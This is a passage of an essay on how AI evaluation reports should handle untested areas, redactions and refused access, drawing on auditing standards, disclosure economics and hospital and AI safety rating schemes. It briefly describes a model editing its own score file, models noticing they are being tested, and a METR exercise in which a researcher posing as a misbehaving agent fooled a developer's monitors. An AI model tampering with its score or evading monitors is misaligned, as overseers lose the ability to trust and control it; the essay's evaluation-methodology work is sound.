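After writing the entries, the evaluator has to decide whether the report can still reach an overall conclusion. Financial auditors have a rule for this in ISA 705, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It applies when an auditor faces a scope limitation, meaning they can't get the evidence needed for an opinion. For example, records may have burned, the company may have hired the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, or managers may have refused access to evidence.

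The auditor considers what errors could have gone undetected because evidence is missing. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it affects the accounts so widely, or so fundamentally, that readers can't set aside the affected part and rely on the rest.

| What the missing evidence could hide | What the auditor gives |
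|---|---|
| Nothing material | An ordinary opinion |
| Something material, but confined | A qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter described |
| Something both material and pervasive | A disclaimer of opinion: the auditor expresses no opinion on the accounts |

A single gap can be pervasive if it is large enough. In one of the standard's illustrations, a joint venture makes up more than 90% of the net assets of a group of companies. The auditor can't get access to the joint venture's managers or auditors, so they disclaim an opinion on the whole group.

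An auditor gives a disclaimer when there isn't enough evidence to form an opinion. If the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong throughout, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which is closer to a failing grade. A refused request is a scope limitation only if the auditor can't get enough evidence another way. For example, an auditor who missed the stock count may be able to count the stock later and work backwards through the sales records. If that gives enough evidence, the opinion needs no qualification. Similarly, an AI evaluator may not need to see a model's chain of thought to establish that the model wrote a working exploit.

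In AI evaluations, the rule separates gaps in coverage from gaps that affect how to interpret every test. Suppose an evaluator tested a model's skill at hacking and planning laboratory experiments, but ran out of time before testing whether it could copy itself to another computer. The report can still give a conclusion "except for self-copying, which we did not test". Now suppose the evaluator can't find out whether the developer removed the model's refusal training. Any failed task might then be a refusal, so the evaluator has no basis for saying what the model can't do in any area.

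Whether a gap is pervasive also depends on the claim. An evaluator who never tested biology can't say whether a model is safe to release, but the same gap doesn't affect a conclusion about whether the model is good at hacking. The evaluator may therefore still be able to give a useful conclusion by narrowing the claim, provided they also narrow the report's title and summary.

ISA 705 forbids an auditor who gives no opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Otherwise readers might remember the clean opinion and forget that there was none on the whole. The auditor must still describe any errors found. Both rules suit AI evaluations. An evaluator who gives no overall conclusion should still report, for example, that the model broke into a test network, because gaps elsewhere in the evaluation don't make that finding doubtful. A list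 of the tests that the model passed is more likely to mislead readers, so it should go in an appendix if it is included at all.

The rule is harder to apply to AI than to accounts. Accounting standards specify what a complete set of accounts contains, and auditors often start from a rough figure for materiality, such as 5% of profit before tax. AI evaluators have neither. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, and thinks it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether the same gap is confined or pervasive.

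Evaluators can make the disagreement less damaging by writing down, before testing begins, which gaps would lead to an "except for" and which would lead to no conclusion. If they wait until the results are in, they will know how much giving no conclusion would disappoint the developer, and may start to see the gap as smaller than it first looked.

### "Nothing has come to our attention"

Auditors also offer a cheaper service that involves less work and gives a weaker conclusion. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, such as a company's environmental report. With reasonable assurance, the level of a full audit, the practitioner gives an opinion that the report is properly prepared in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner says only that, based on the work done, nothing has come to their attention that causes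 them to believe the report is materially wrong.

A surveyor who quickly inspects every room of a house gives limited assurance, while one who inspects the house thoroughly but finds the cellar locked gives a qualified opinion. A short AI evaluation often both rushes its checks and leaves some areas unassessed. If the report mentions only the shortage of time, readers will think that every area was at least briefly checked.

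Someone who had done no work could truthfully use the negative wording too. To address this, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to do enough work to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The report must summarise that work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a full engagement would have given. A practitioner who finds a sign of a material error must do more work until they can either conclude that the error is unlikely or establish that it exists.

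That last duty would be valuable in AI evaluations. On the fourth day of a five-day test, an evaluator might notice a model editing the file that records its own score, and may not have time to find out why. The statement "Nothing has come to our attention" would then be false, and the evaluator should either ask for more days or report the incident as an open question.

It is less clear that readers notice the difference between the two kinds of assurance. *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment in which people read a company's sustainability report with different assurance statements. When the assurance came from a large accounting firm, readers had more confidence in the report if it was reasonable assurance rather than limited. When it came from a specialist consultant, the level of assurance made no significant difference.

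This was one experiment on another subject, but it suggests that readers may judge an evaluation mainly by who did it. That is discouraging for AI, since most outside evaluators look more like specialist consultants than large accounting firms. An evaluator who uses the negative form should therefore state in the same sentence how much work was done: "In five days, with filters on and about 40 attempts at each task, we saw no sign that the model could do this." The sentence is clumsy, but readers who have never heard of limited assurance can tell from it that the evaluation was brief.

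### Evaluators who stopped short of a conclusion

AI evaluators have published results that amount to partial or complete disclaimers, though they rarely use the auditors' terms. In September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks in AI research and long unsupervised work. The models did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

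It had three reasons. When people read through the models' work, the reasoning and planning looked strong. A little work on the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, had raised the models' scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

Other evaluators can use the second and third reasons as a check. If scores were still rising when access ended, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit and shouldn't report one. Recording the best score at the end of each day would show whether they were. Suppose a model solved 12 of 50 tasks on the first day, 19 on the third and 27 on the fifth. The evaluator shouldn't report 27 as the model's limit. If the model had instead solved 26, 27 and 27, a cautious upper estimate would be easier to defend, although a better method might still have raised the score.

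METR later reached a similar position on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found no significant evidence of dangerous capabilities in either model, but said its testing was too limited to set firm bounds on what they could do. *Evaluation reports*, METR's index of its work, dates the evaluation to 31 January 2025 and marks it as a partnership with the developers.

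An auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole, whereas METR reported what the models had achieved but gave no firm opinion on what they could not do. This is often the right form for a capability evaluation done with limited access, since a shortage of time and tools mostly leads evaluators to underestimate what models can do. The report should state the models' achievements separately from the lack of a firm opinion on their limits, so that nobody reads the two together as "METR found the models safe".

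According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo had received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no new cases of egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. The system card adds that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

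This decision was sound under the auditors' rule. A model's awareness of being tested can affect every test of its behaviour, so the gap was pervasive, and Apollo could not have handled it by giving a conclusion that applied "except for" that gap. A company might also like to quote a preliminary result like Apollo's, but the system card made that much harder by stating that the result was not evidence in either direction.

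Apollo arguably gave up too much by drawing no conclusion from its tests. A model that sabotaged its work even while suspecting a test would be alarming, and the tests gave some evidence against that. But readers would have had trouble using such weak evidence, and many would have overestimated it. A more serious worry is that models now recognise tests so often that evaluators could end up drawing no conclusions from any test of behaviour. The entry should then explain what would make a conclusion possible, as Apollo partly did by pointing to further experiments. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real work would help, as would tools that detect unspoken suspicion.

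Deeper access has already produced findings on some questions that would otherwise be marked "untested". An outsider with only an interface would have to use that label for whether a company's monitoring software would catch a misbehaving AI agent. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of such an agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because the models would have to do that thinking where monitors could read it.

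### Evidence that readers cannot see

When a developer won't publish some of the evidence an evaluator has seen, readers need to know how much of the conclusion depends on it. In its review of the 2025 sabotage report, METR examined how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether anything it removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

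The redactions were fairly small. They covered details of how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could trust that the unmarked passages were complete. METR thought publishing the details would have brought little benefit for safety or transparency, or even done harm.

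The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise what it had removed, and the final report described it more fully. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report", but said that its agreement about Opus 4.1 was based on redacted information. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion about Opus 4.1, because they cannot check it against the published evidence as they can for Opus 4.

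A short redaction statement can give the main point of such a review, which in the best case is that nothing important is missing. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. None of these redactions affected the conclusions.

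Other statements are qualified. METR's Frontier Risk Report says that, "except where explicitly noted", the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Stating the exception is honest, but readers have to search a long report to find where it applies, so it would be better to list the places in the statement itself.

By November, METR's statements had become more specific. According to its review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR had set out this approach to transparency on 14 October. The right to disclose is essential because a developer could otherwise redact both the evidence and the notice that evidence was missing.

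The approach was much harder to apply in the accompanying study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and descriptions elsewhere in the text together cover every redaction that was important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that some of the missing material was hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect.

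The auditors' rule about giving no conclusion concerns evidence that the auditor could not get. METR had seen the evidence that its readers are missing, so the rule did not prevent it from giving a conclusion, however central that evidence was. Readers do face a pervasive gap, and those who don't trust METR's judgement have little else to go on. The table shows which of METR's reasons they would be accepting on trust.

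Readers also need to know why the evidence is missing. Anthropic gives two general reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The public has a strong interest in the first kind of secrecy and a weaker one in the second. If an entry is marked only "confidential", readers can't tell which reason applied. The evaluator should also state whether it judged the secrecy justified, as METR did in its 2025 review.

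A redaction statement also does not cover requests that the developer declined at the start, because information the evaluator never received does not need to be redacted later. The evaluator could truthfully write that the developer made no important redactions even if the developer had refused to share the most important document. Declined requests therefore need their own entries, giving what the evaluator asked for, what it received instead and which conclusion was weakened as a result. Transluce has promised to publish this kind of record for its pilot with OpenAI.

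### Long lists, lost caveats and convenient blanks

A careful evaluator's list of what was not assessed could easily run to fifty entries, and few readers would finish it, so they might miss the most important gap. Sorting the entries by their effect on the conclusion helps a great deal. METR's 2025 review labelled each issue minor, significant or critical. An earlier draft had 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version had nine and three, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. Someone with ten minutes can read three significant issues properly. Entries that couldn't change any conclusion can go in an appendix.

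Important omissions should appear beside the result they affect. In a table of results, this means writing "not tested" in the cell where the score would have gone, rather than leaving out the row and explaining its absence at the back. METR's tables of claims similarly put the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement on the same line.

Even a prominent "not assessed" entry may be left out when other people report the result. METR put the notice about redactions at the start of its November study, before any findings. Many people read only the headline and summary line of a news story. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, these mention that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but not the redactions.

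A fuller summary can still be short. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gave the same headline figure and then reported, in one short paragraph, that METR had lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and that the company had redacted much of the best evidence. In the same paragraph, Lorica explained that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Lorica still thought the central finding was significant.

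Evaluators can't control headlines, but they can write the sentence journalists are most likely to copy. Journalists are more likely to repeat a caveat if it is in the same sentence as the figure, as in "About twice as fast, judging largely from evidence we can't publish," than if it appears several paragraphs away. When there is no conclusion, the summary should say so first, since a reporter who finds a reassuring detail first may build the story around it.

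Blanks can also protect a weak model. Many schemes work out an overall score from whatever questions the evaluator managed to answer, which in effect assumes that the model would have done equally well on the others. A developer who controls access can take advantage of this. Suppose there are *n* questions, the model would fail *f* of them, and the developer can keep the evaluator away from *b* of those failures. The pass rate on the remaining questions is

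(*n* − *f*) / (*n* − *b*).

If a model fails four of ten questions, its true pass rate is 60%. If the developer blocks two of the failures, the published rate rises to 75%, and if it blocks all four, the published rate rises to 100%.

Limiting the number of unanswered questions reduces the problem. If the scheme gives no overall grade when more than two of the ten questions are unanswered, this developer can get 75% at most. Medicare's hospital ratings have a similar rule. A hospital receives no stars unless it has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be either mortality or safety of care. A hospital with no data on safety can therefore still qualify through its mortality measures. An AI scheme could avoid this by naming questions that must be answered, such as whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons, and giving no overall grade if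 any of them is left blank.

Such a limit might tempt an evaluator with three blanks, one too many, to run a token test of twenty prompts on the last afternoon to bring the number down to two. The scheme should therefore set a minimum amount of testing for each question in advance, and count anything less as a blank when deciding whether to give a grade. The report can still include the twenty results, marked "partly tested".

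Under a strict limit, a good model will sometimes get no grade because the evaluator fell ill or the test software broke. This does real harm, especially to a small company whose customers expect a grade. The evaluator can reduce the harm by publishing the results for each question and offering a date for the missing tests. Counting every blank as a failure would be harsher, since a developer who had offered full access would lose marks for problems on the evaluator's side.

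## Deciding what a refusal of access does to the score

A developer's refusal to give access may be evidence about the model, because the developer chose to refuse and may have known what the evaluator would find. If a developer won't share its own sabotage tests, a reader can reasonably wonder whether the results were bad. Tests missed because the evaluator ran out of time or its software broke aren't evidence about the model, since those problems would have happened whether the model was safe or dangerous.

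Many gaps in access are only partly refusals. A developer that offers five days when the evaluator asked for twenty has refused fifteen of them. Another developer might offer full access only if it can veto the report, and the evaluator might turn that down. Sometimes the developer can't supply the evidence, because it never ran the test or because a contract with a customer forbids sharing it. The not-assessed entry should therefore also give the date of the request and the developer's reason. Evaluators should make their requests before testing starts, because a developer that is first asked for its training records on the last afternoon hasn't really refused if it doesn't supply them in time.

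### Why silence might mean the worst

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), made the standard argument about silence, which is that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who withholds information. If buyers do this, all sellers except the worst have a reason to disclose.

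Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is safest. Each can publish its true score or withhold it. Buyers know the five scores but not who got which, so they treat every developer that withholds its score as having the average of the unpublished scores.

| Scores still unpublished | What buyers assume about a silent developer | Highest scorer who gains by publishing |
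|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | The developer with 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | The developer with 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | The developer with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Each time a developer publishes its score, the average among those still silent falls, which gives the next developer a reason to publish too. Eventually all of them publish voluntarily except the one that scored 1, and buyers correctly infer its score from its silence.

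This depends on several assumptions. Developers must know their own scores, and buyers must know that they do. Published scores must be true, or at least checkable. Buyers have to notice the silence, which means knowing that somebody asked, and be suspicious enough to lower their estimate. Developers must care what buyers think. Finally, publishing must cost nothing.

The last assumption often doesn't hold for AI developers. Giving an outsider a model's weights creates a security risk, and publishing training details may help competitors. Suppose disclosure harms each developer in the example by the equivalent of 1.2 points. The developers with 5 and 4 still publish. Buyers assume a silent developer has a 2, so the developer with 3 would gain only one point by publishing and stays silent. The silent developers now have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a buyer who assumes the worst is wrong about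 two of them.

How much a refusal should worry a reader depends on how often safe developers refuse as well. Let *q* be the share of models with a serious fault, *a* the share of developers with faulty models who refuse a request, and *b* the share of developers with sound models who refuse it. After a refusal, the chance that the model has the fault is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If 30% of models have a given fault, and 60% of developers with faulty models refuse access compared with 20% of those with sound models, a refusal raises the probability of a fault from 30% to 56%. If half of the developers with sound models refuse, perhaps because the request was for the weights, the probability rises only to 34%. Assuming the worst after a refusal is correct only if no developer with a sound model would refuse. Refusing to share a system prompt is more suspicious than refusing to share weights,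 because developers with sound models have less reason to do it.

### Whether people draw the inference

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game much like the example above. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could only reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Disclosure was free, so if receivers had been fully sceptical, every sender with a number above 1 would have gained by revealing it.

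Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld numbers, and their stated beliefs showed the same mistake as their guesses. Senders who withheld more tended to expect receivers to be generous, and on average they predicted the receivers' guesses accurately, so withholding was a sensible response to gullible receivers.

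Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. That is troubling for AI, because buyers rarely find out what a developer kept back, and may wait years for an incident that reveals it. On the other hand, participants guessing numbers for small sums may be less careful than a hospital's purchasing department.

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, and the films they withhold tend to be worse than average. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, compared withheld films with others of similar quality and found that the withheld films earned more at the box office. This is evidence from an actual market that audiences did not treat the missing reviews as a bad sign.

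The studios chose which films to withhold, so some other difference between the films might explain part of the gain. Even so, the result matches the laboratory one, where withholding information also benefited those who did it. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". People who run a rating scheme could do this by publishing the names of those that refused. They could also make the inference for readers and lower the grade, as an American hospital grader did.

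### Leapfrog's low scores for hospitals that didn't answer

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit, gives most general hospitals in the United States a safety grade from A to F twice a year, using federal data and its own voluntary survey. When a hospital skipped the survey, Leapfrog used to fill some of the gaps with the average score of similar hospitals. According to the trial court's order, filed with the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), Leapfrog came to see this as an undeserved benefit, because hospitals that skipped it could share in the good scores of those that had answered.

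In autumn 2024 Leapfrog changed the rule for four of its 22 measures: computerised prescribing, bar codes for checking medicines, specialist staffing in intensive care and hand hygiene. It began giving hospitals without a recent score one based on the lowest that any participating hospital had earned. These scores were 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100, a total of 60 out of 400. In spring 2025 participating hospitals averaged 362, and none had the lowest score on all four measures.

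The four low scores assigned to these hospitals also made up 31% of the grade instead of 24%, because Leapfrog left three other survey measures out of the calculation and spread their weight over the rest.

Five hospitals in the Palm Beach area of Florida, owned by Tenet Healthcare, sued Leapfrog in April 2025. They had stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic to free their staff for other work. In 2021, when they last took part, they scored 370 out of 400 on the same four measures. After the change, at least four of the five got a lower grade, and the order's text and its table disagree about the fifth. The hospitals argued that Leapfrog was misleading patients by presenting a decision not to fill in a survey as poor safety.

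Their executives described patients who had acted on the grades. One man with an open fracture of the finger left against medical advice after his daughter looked up the hospital, although it had a specialist hand surgery unit. At another hospital, the share of people who said they would choose it fell from 78% to 55% in under a year. The executives had an interest in blaming the grades, but an insurer seems to have misread them too. Humana Military wrote to several of the hospitals urging them to improve their safety performance, and gave no sign of knowing that they hadn't taken the survey.

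In its defence, Leapfrog argued, much as the economists do, that hospitals avoid the survey to hide poor safety. It also said the four scores made little difference. Its expert testified that the hospitals' grades stayed the same when he removed those scores and spread their weight over the other measures. The hospitals' expert filled the gaps with average scores and reached a different conclusion. Judge Donald Middlebrooks found that the evidence did not settle which expert was right.

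He nevertheless ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026, finding Leapfrog's practices unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. He was not persuaded that the hospitals had something to hide. Leapfrog's own chief executive, Leah Binder, had testified that the survey takes about two weeks of staff time, and the judge thought this burden was enough to explain why a hospital might skip it. Neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether hospitals that skipped the survey did worse. In the formula above, Leapfrog had assumed that *b* was close to zero without measuring it.

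Much of the ruling concerned what readers could see. Elsewhere on its website Leapfrog used a question mark and the words "Declined to Report", but for these four measures it showed a low score. A footnote explained that Leapfrog had assigned the score, but a marketing professor testified that reaching the footnote took 23 clicks. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document explaining the method. Leapfrog also told readers that the grade reflected a hospital's safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey".

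The judge thought that even a zero would have misled readers, who would take it for poor performance "when in fact the simple truth is that the hospital did not participate". For the five hospitals, his injunction therefore bars Leapfrog from assigning assumed scores, using different values or weights for hospitals that don't participate, or otherwise lowering a grade because a hospital withheld data. One of Leapfrog's expert advisers had written that if the goal was to penalise these hospitals, Leapfrog should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner". The injunction appears to rule out even an openly stated penalty if it is part of the safety grade.

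The penalty had increased participation, which rose from 73% to 79% after the change. The judge saw this as evidence of coercion and found nothing in the record to show that the penalty had made patients safer.

### What happened when the low scores went

The ruling covered only five hospitals, but Leapfrog applied it to the whole country. The Leapfrog Group explained in *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) that it doesn't change a national programme for individual hospitals. It listed 450 hospitals that had not answered its 2024 or 2025 survey as "Grade Not Assigned". By the autumn there were 447 such hospitals and 2,366 with grades, according to Castro's *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (2026). Nearly one eligible hospital in six had no grade.

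Low grades almost disappeared that autumn, when only three hospitals in the country had an F and 35 had a D. The headline of Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* linked the drop in low grades in the spring to the removal of hospitals that hadn't participated. A reader who compared the two years without knowing this might think hospitals had suddenly become much safer.

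The new label may also make some of them look better than they are. Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) reported that the same five hospitals had low ratings from the federal government and from a service run by the Mayo Clinic. *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* called the decision a threat to patient safety and said that the court had ignored a large body of evidence that these hospitals were harming patients. Healthcare Brew wrote that the ungraded hospitals "escaped judgement". If patients are as trusting as the receivers in the laboratory, some will now choose a bad hospital because its page shows no grade.

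Leapfrog could have avoided part of this problem by publishing the federal results on their own, under a heading saying they were not a full grade. Those results don't depend on the hospital's cooperation. An AI evaluator can likewise test a public interface, which a developer can't easily prevent, and report the results beside a note that the developer refused deeper access.

In June the judge refused to reconsider, rejecting three free-speech arguments (Twenter, 2026). Leapfrog filed its opening brief with the Eleventh Circuit in September (The Leapfrog Group, 2026), and the last brief in the appeal is due on 18 December (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). Florida's attorney general has since brought a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*).

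An AI evaluator can't treat the ruling as a general legal rule, since one trial judge applied one state's law and a higher court may reverse him. Whatever happens on appeal, the evidence that hardly anyone who saw Leapfrog's grades read its published rule will remain useful.

### An F that doesn't mean failure

CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, was more open about its penalty. In explaining its scores, it defined an F as "failure to disclose". Companies that answered its questionnaire started at D and could rise to A if they followed best practice, so a heavy polluter that answered could rank above a clean company that didn't.

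That ordering makes sense if the letters measure disclosure, but most people read an F as a mark for bad work. According to SLR Consulting's *CDP Results* (2023), CDP said that an F does not necessarily mean a failure in environmental stewardship.

The press coverage was partly reassuring. Portala (2022), in *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows*, reported that more than 29,500 companies had received an F and explained in the same sentence that they had failed to provide information. But the article also described the A-to-F scale as a snapshot of companies' "disclosure and environmental performance". Someone who remembered that description and later saw a single company's F could easily think that CDP had examined the company and found its environmental performance poor.

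This is only one article, and its subject was the lack of disclosure, so the reason for the F was hard to leave out. A list of investments with one letter beside each name would be less likely to include that reason. More than 29,500 companies got the same F, so an investor also couldn't use it to tell a careful company from a reckless one.

The same caution applies to the higher grades. CDP says on its help page that a company's overall score reflects the quality and maturity of its disclosure, "rather than absolute environmental performance". An investor who sees only the letter grade would have to look up that page to learn this.

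### Silence in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public documents, plus a 35-question survey that the institute sent to the companies in April. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

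Not answering the survey counts against a company directly, because taking part is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. There is no fixed penalty, because the experts choose their own weights. If they weighted those ten indicators equally, this one would be worth a sixtieth of the overall grade, at most about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. That is small, but Z.ai answered the survey and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

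Silence can also affect a company's grade indirectly, by leaving the experts with less to read. In the previous edition's evidence sheets, the section on outside testing of models listed what OpenAI had reported about its testers' access, their right to publish and the longest time any of them had. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were "Not Mentioned". The Future of Life Institute left each expert to decide whether those companies did no outside testing or just hadn't talked about it.

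All five companies that answered this year scored higher than the four that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. The gap could arise because safer companies are more willing to answer, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts, or because the companies are equally safe and the experts mark down the ones they know less about. We can't tell which from the grades. The institute acknowledges that companies' control over disclosure makes it difficult to separate poor transparency from "poor strategy and implementation".

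In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had answered the survey for the first time. xAI was among them and Meta was not. In the July 2026 edition, Meta answered and xAI did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering or not answering the survey doesn't explain the whole change, because Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and the experts had other criticisms of xAI, such as gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

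The wording of some criticisms makes this harder to sort out. In its advice to xAI, the institute says there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This could mean that xAI has no such team, or that xAI hasn't told anyone about it. "We asked about the safety team and received no answer" would be clearer, if that is what happened.

The index publishes which companies answered, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this, naming all four that hadn't. The institute also gives its experts background on Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of publishing safety documents. A missing document is weaker evidence of a fault in a country where companies don't normally publish it.

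One fairer way would be to publish two scores for each company, one counting every unanswered question as a bad answer and the other counting every one as a good answer. Suppose a company passes seven of the eight checks it allows and refuses two more. Its result lies between 70% and 90%. A sceptical buyer can use the 70% without anyone claiming that the company failed the checks it refused.

### Refusals that never become public

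Leapfrog, CDP and the Future of Life Institute each had a list of organisations they might grade, so readers could see which ones hadn't cooperated. An evaluator that works by agreement with developers may not have such a list to publish. In the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report, METR let each participating company withdraw without public notice at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information.

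METR does not say whether any company besides the four in the report joined and then withdrew, and under these terms readers couldn't expect to find out. A company may be absent from the report because METR never invited it, because it declined, or because it withdrew after seeing METR's private draft. Only the last would be a strong warning sign.

This removes the pressure to disclose in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers can't be suspicious of a refusal they don't know about. It can also make the published results look better than they should. Suppose six companies join a study, two of them learn that their monitoring is poor, and both leave. The report then covers four companies with reasonable monitoring. Each finding is accurate, but a reader who takes the four as typical of companies that agreed to scrutiny will be too optimistic.

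METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. In return, it got more direct access than in earlier evaluations, and the companies had no right to approve the final public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

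One or more of the four would quite possibly have stayed away if leaving had meant public embarrassment, so letting them leave silently may have been justified for a first attempt. It is harder to defend once the process is established, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

An evaluator could publish the list of invited companies before the work starts and say that the report will mark each one as "took part", "declined" or "withdrew". A company that fears being marked "withdrew" can decline at the start, when it knows no more than the public does about what the evaluator will find. Declining at that point reveals less than withdrawing after seeing a private draft, so cautious companies might accept these terms. If they don't, the evaluator could publish only the number of withdrawals. Reporting that one company withdrew after seeing its draft wouldn't identify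 the company for certain, though in an industry this small people would guess.

### Giving the refusal its own line

A refusal tells readers something about the developer, and possibly something about the model. Leapfrog's mistake was to turn it into a number on a scale that readers understood as a measurement of safety. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the refusal separately:

"We have no result for sabotage. We asked for the company's internal test reports on 3 March, and it declined on 10 March, citing commercial secrecy. Three of the four other developers we asked shared theirs."

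The last sentence of this invented example, like the rest of it, helps the reader judge how suspicious to be. Commercial secrecy is a less convincing reason for refusing if most comparable developers agreed to give access, but if none did, the refusal is little evidence about this particular developer. Evaluators who keep such records could eventually also estimate *a* and *b* by checking what they find when a developer that once refused later grants access.

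A scheme can reasonably grade cooperation too, if that grade has its own name, such as "openness", and never counts towards the safety grade. The scheme should publish its list of requests in advance, make the same requests of every developer and accept a secure alternative where one exists, such as reading a document on the company's premises. A small company may need extra time to respond, just as some hospitals struggled to spare two weeks of staff time.

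A separate mark for openness puts less pressure on developers than Leapfrog's rule put on hospitals, because a developer with a bad model would accept a low mark for openness to keep a D for safety out of the headlines. Buyers and regulators can make up the difference, since they can penalize a refusal without claiming to know what it hides. A hospital could decline to buy any system whose developer withheld its test results, and a regulator with the legal power could make disclosure a condition of sale. Developers would then lose business for refusing, and no one would have to publish a safety score for a test that never took place.

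## Testing the wording on readers

An evaluator choosing between a capped grade, a range, a not-assessed entry and an access label is partly guessing how people will read them. Researchers have tested similar wording on readers of health advice, official statistics and intelligence reports. In most of these studies, they randomly assigned people to different versions of the same text, so a consistent difference in the answers would come from the wording.

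Several of the studies report an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Confidence intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. It described a professor whose experiment had produced a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and listed six interpretations of this result. All six were false, though the instructions allowed for any number to be true. The researchers accepted an average of 3.45 statements, the master's students 3.24, and the first-years, who had never studied confidence intervals, 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers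 rejected all six.

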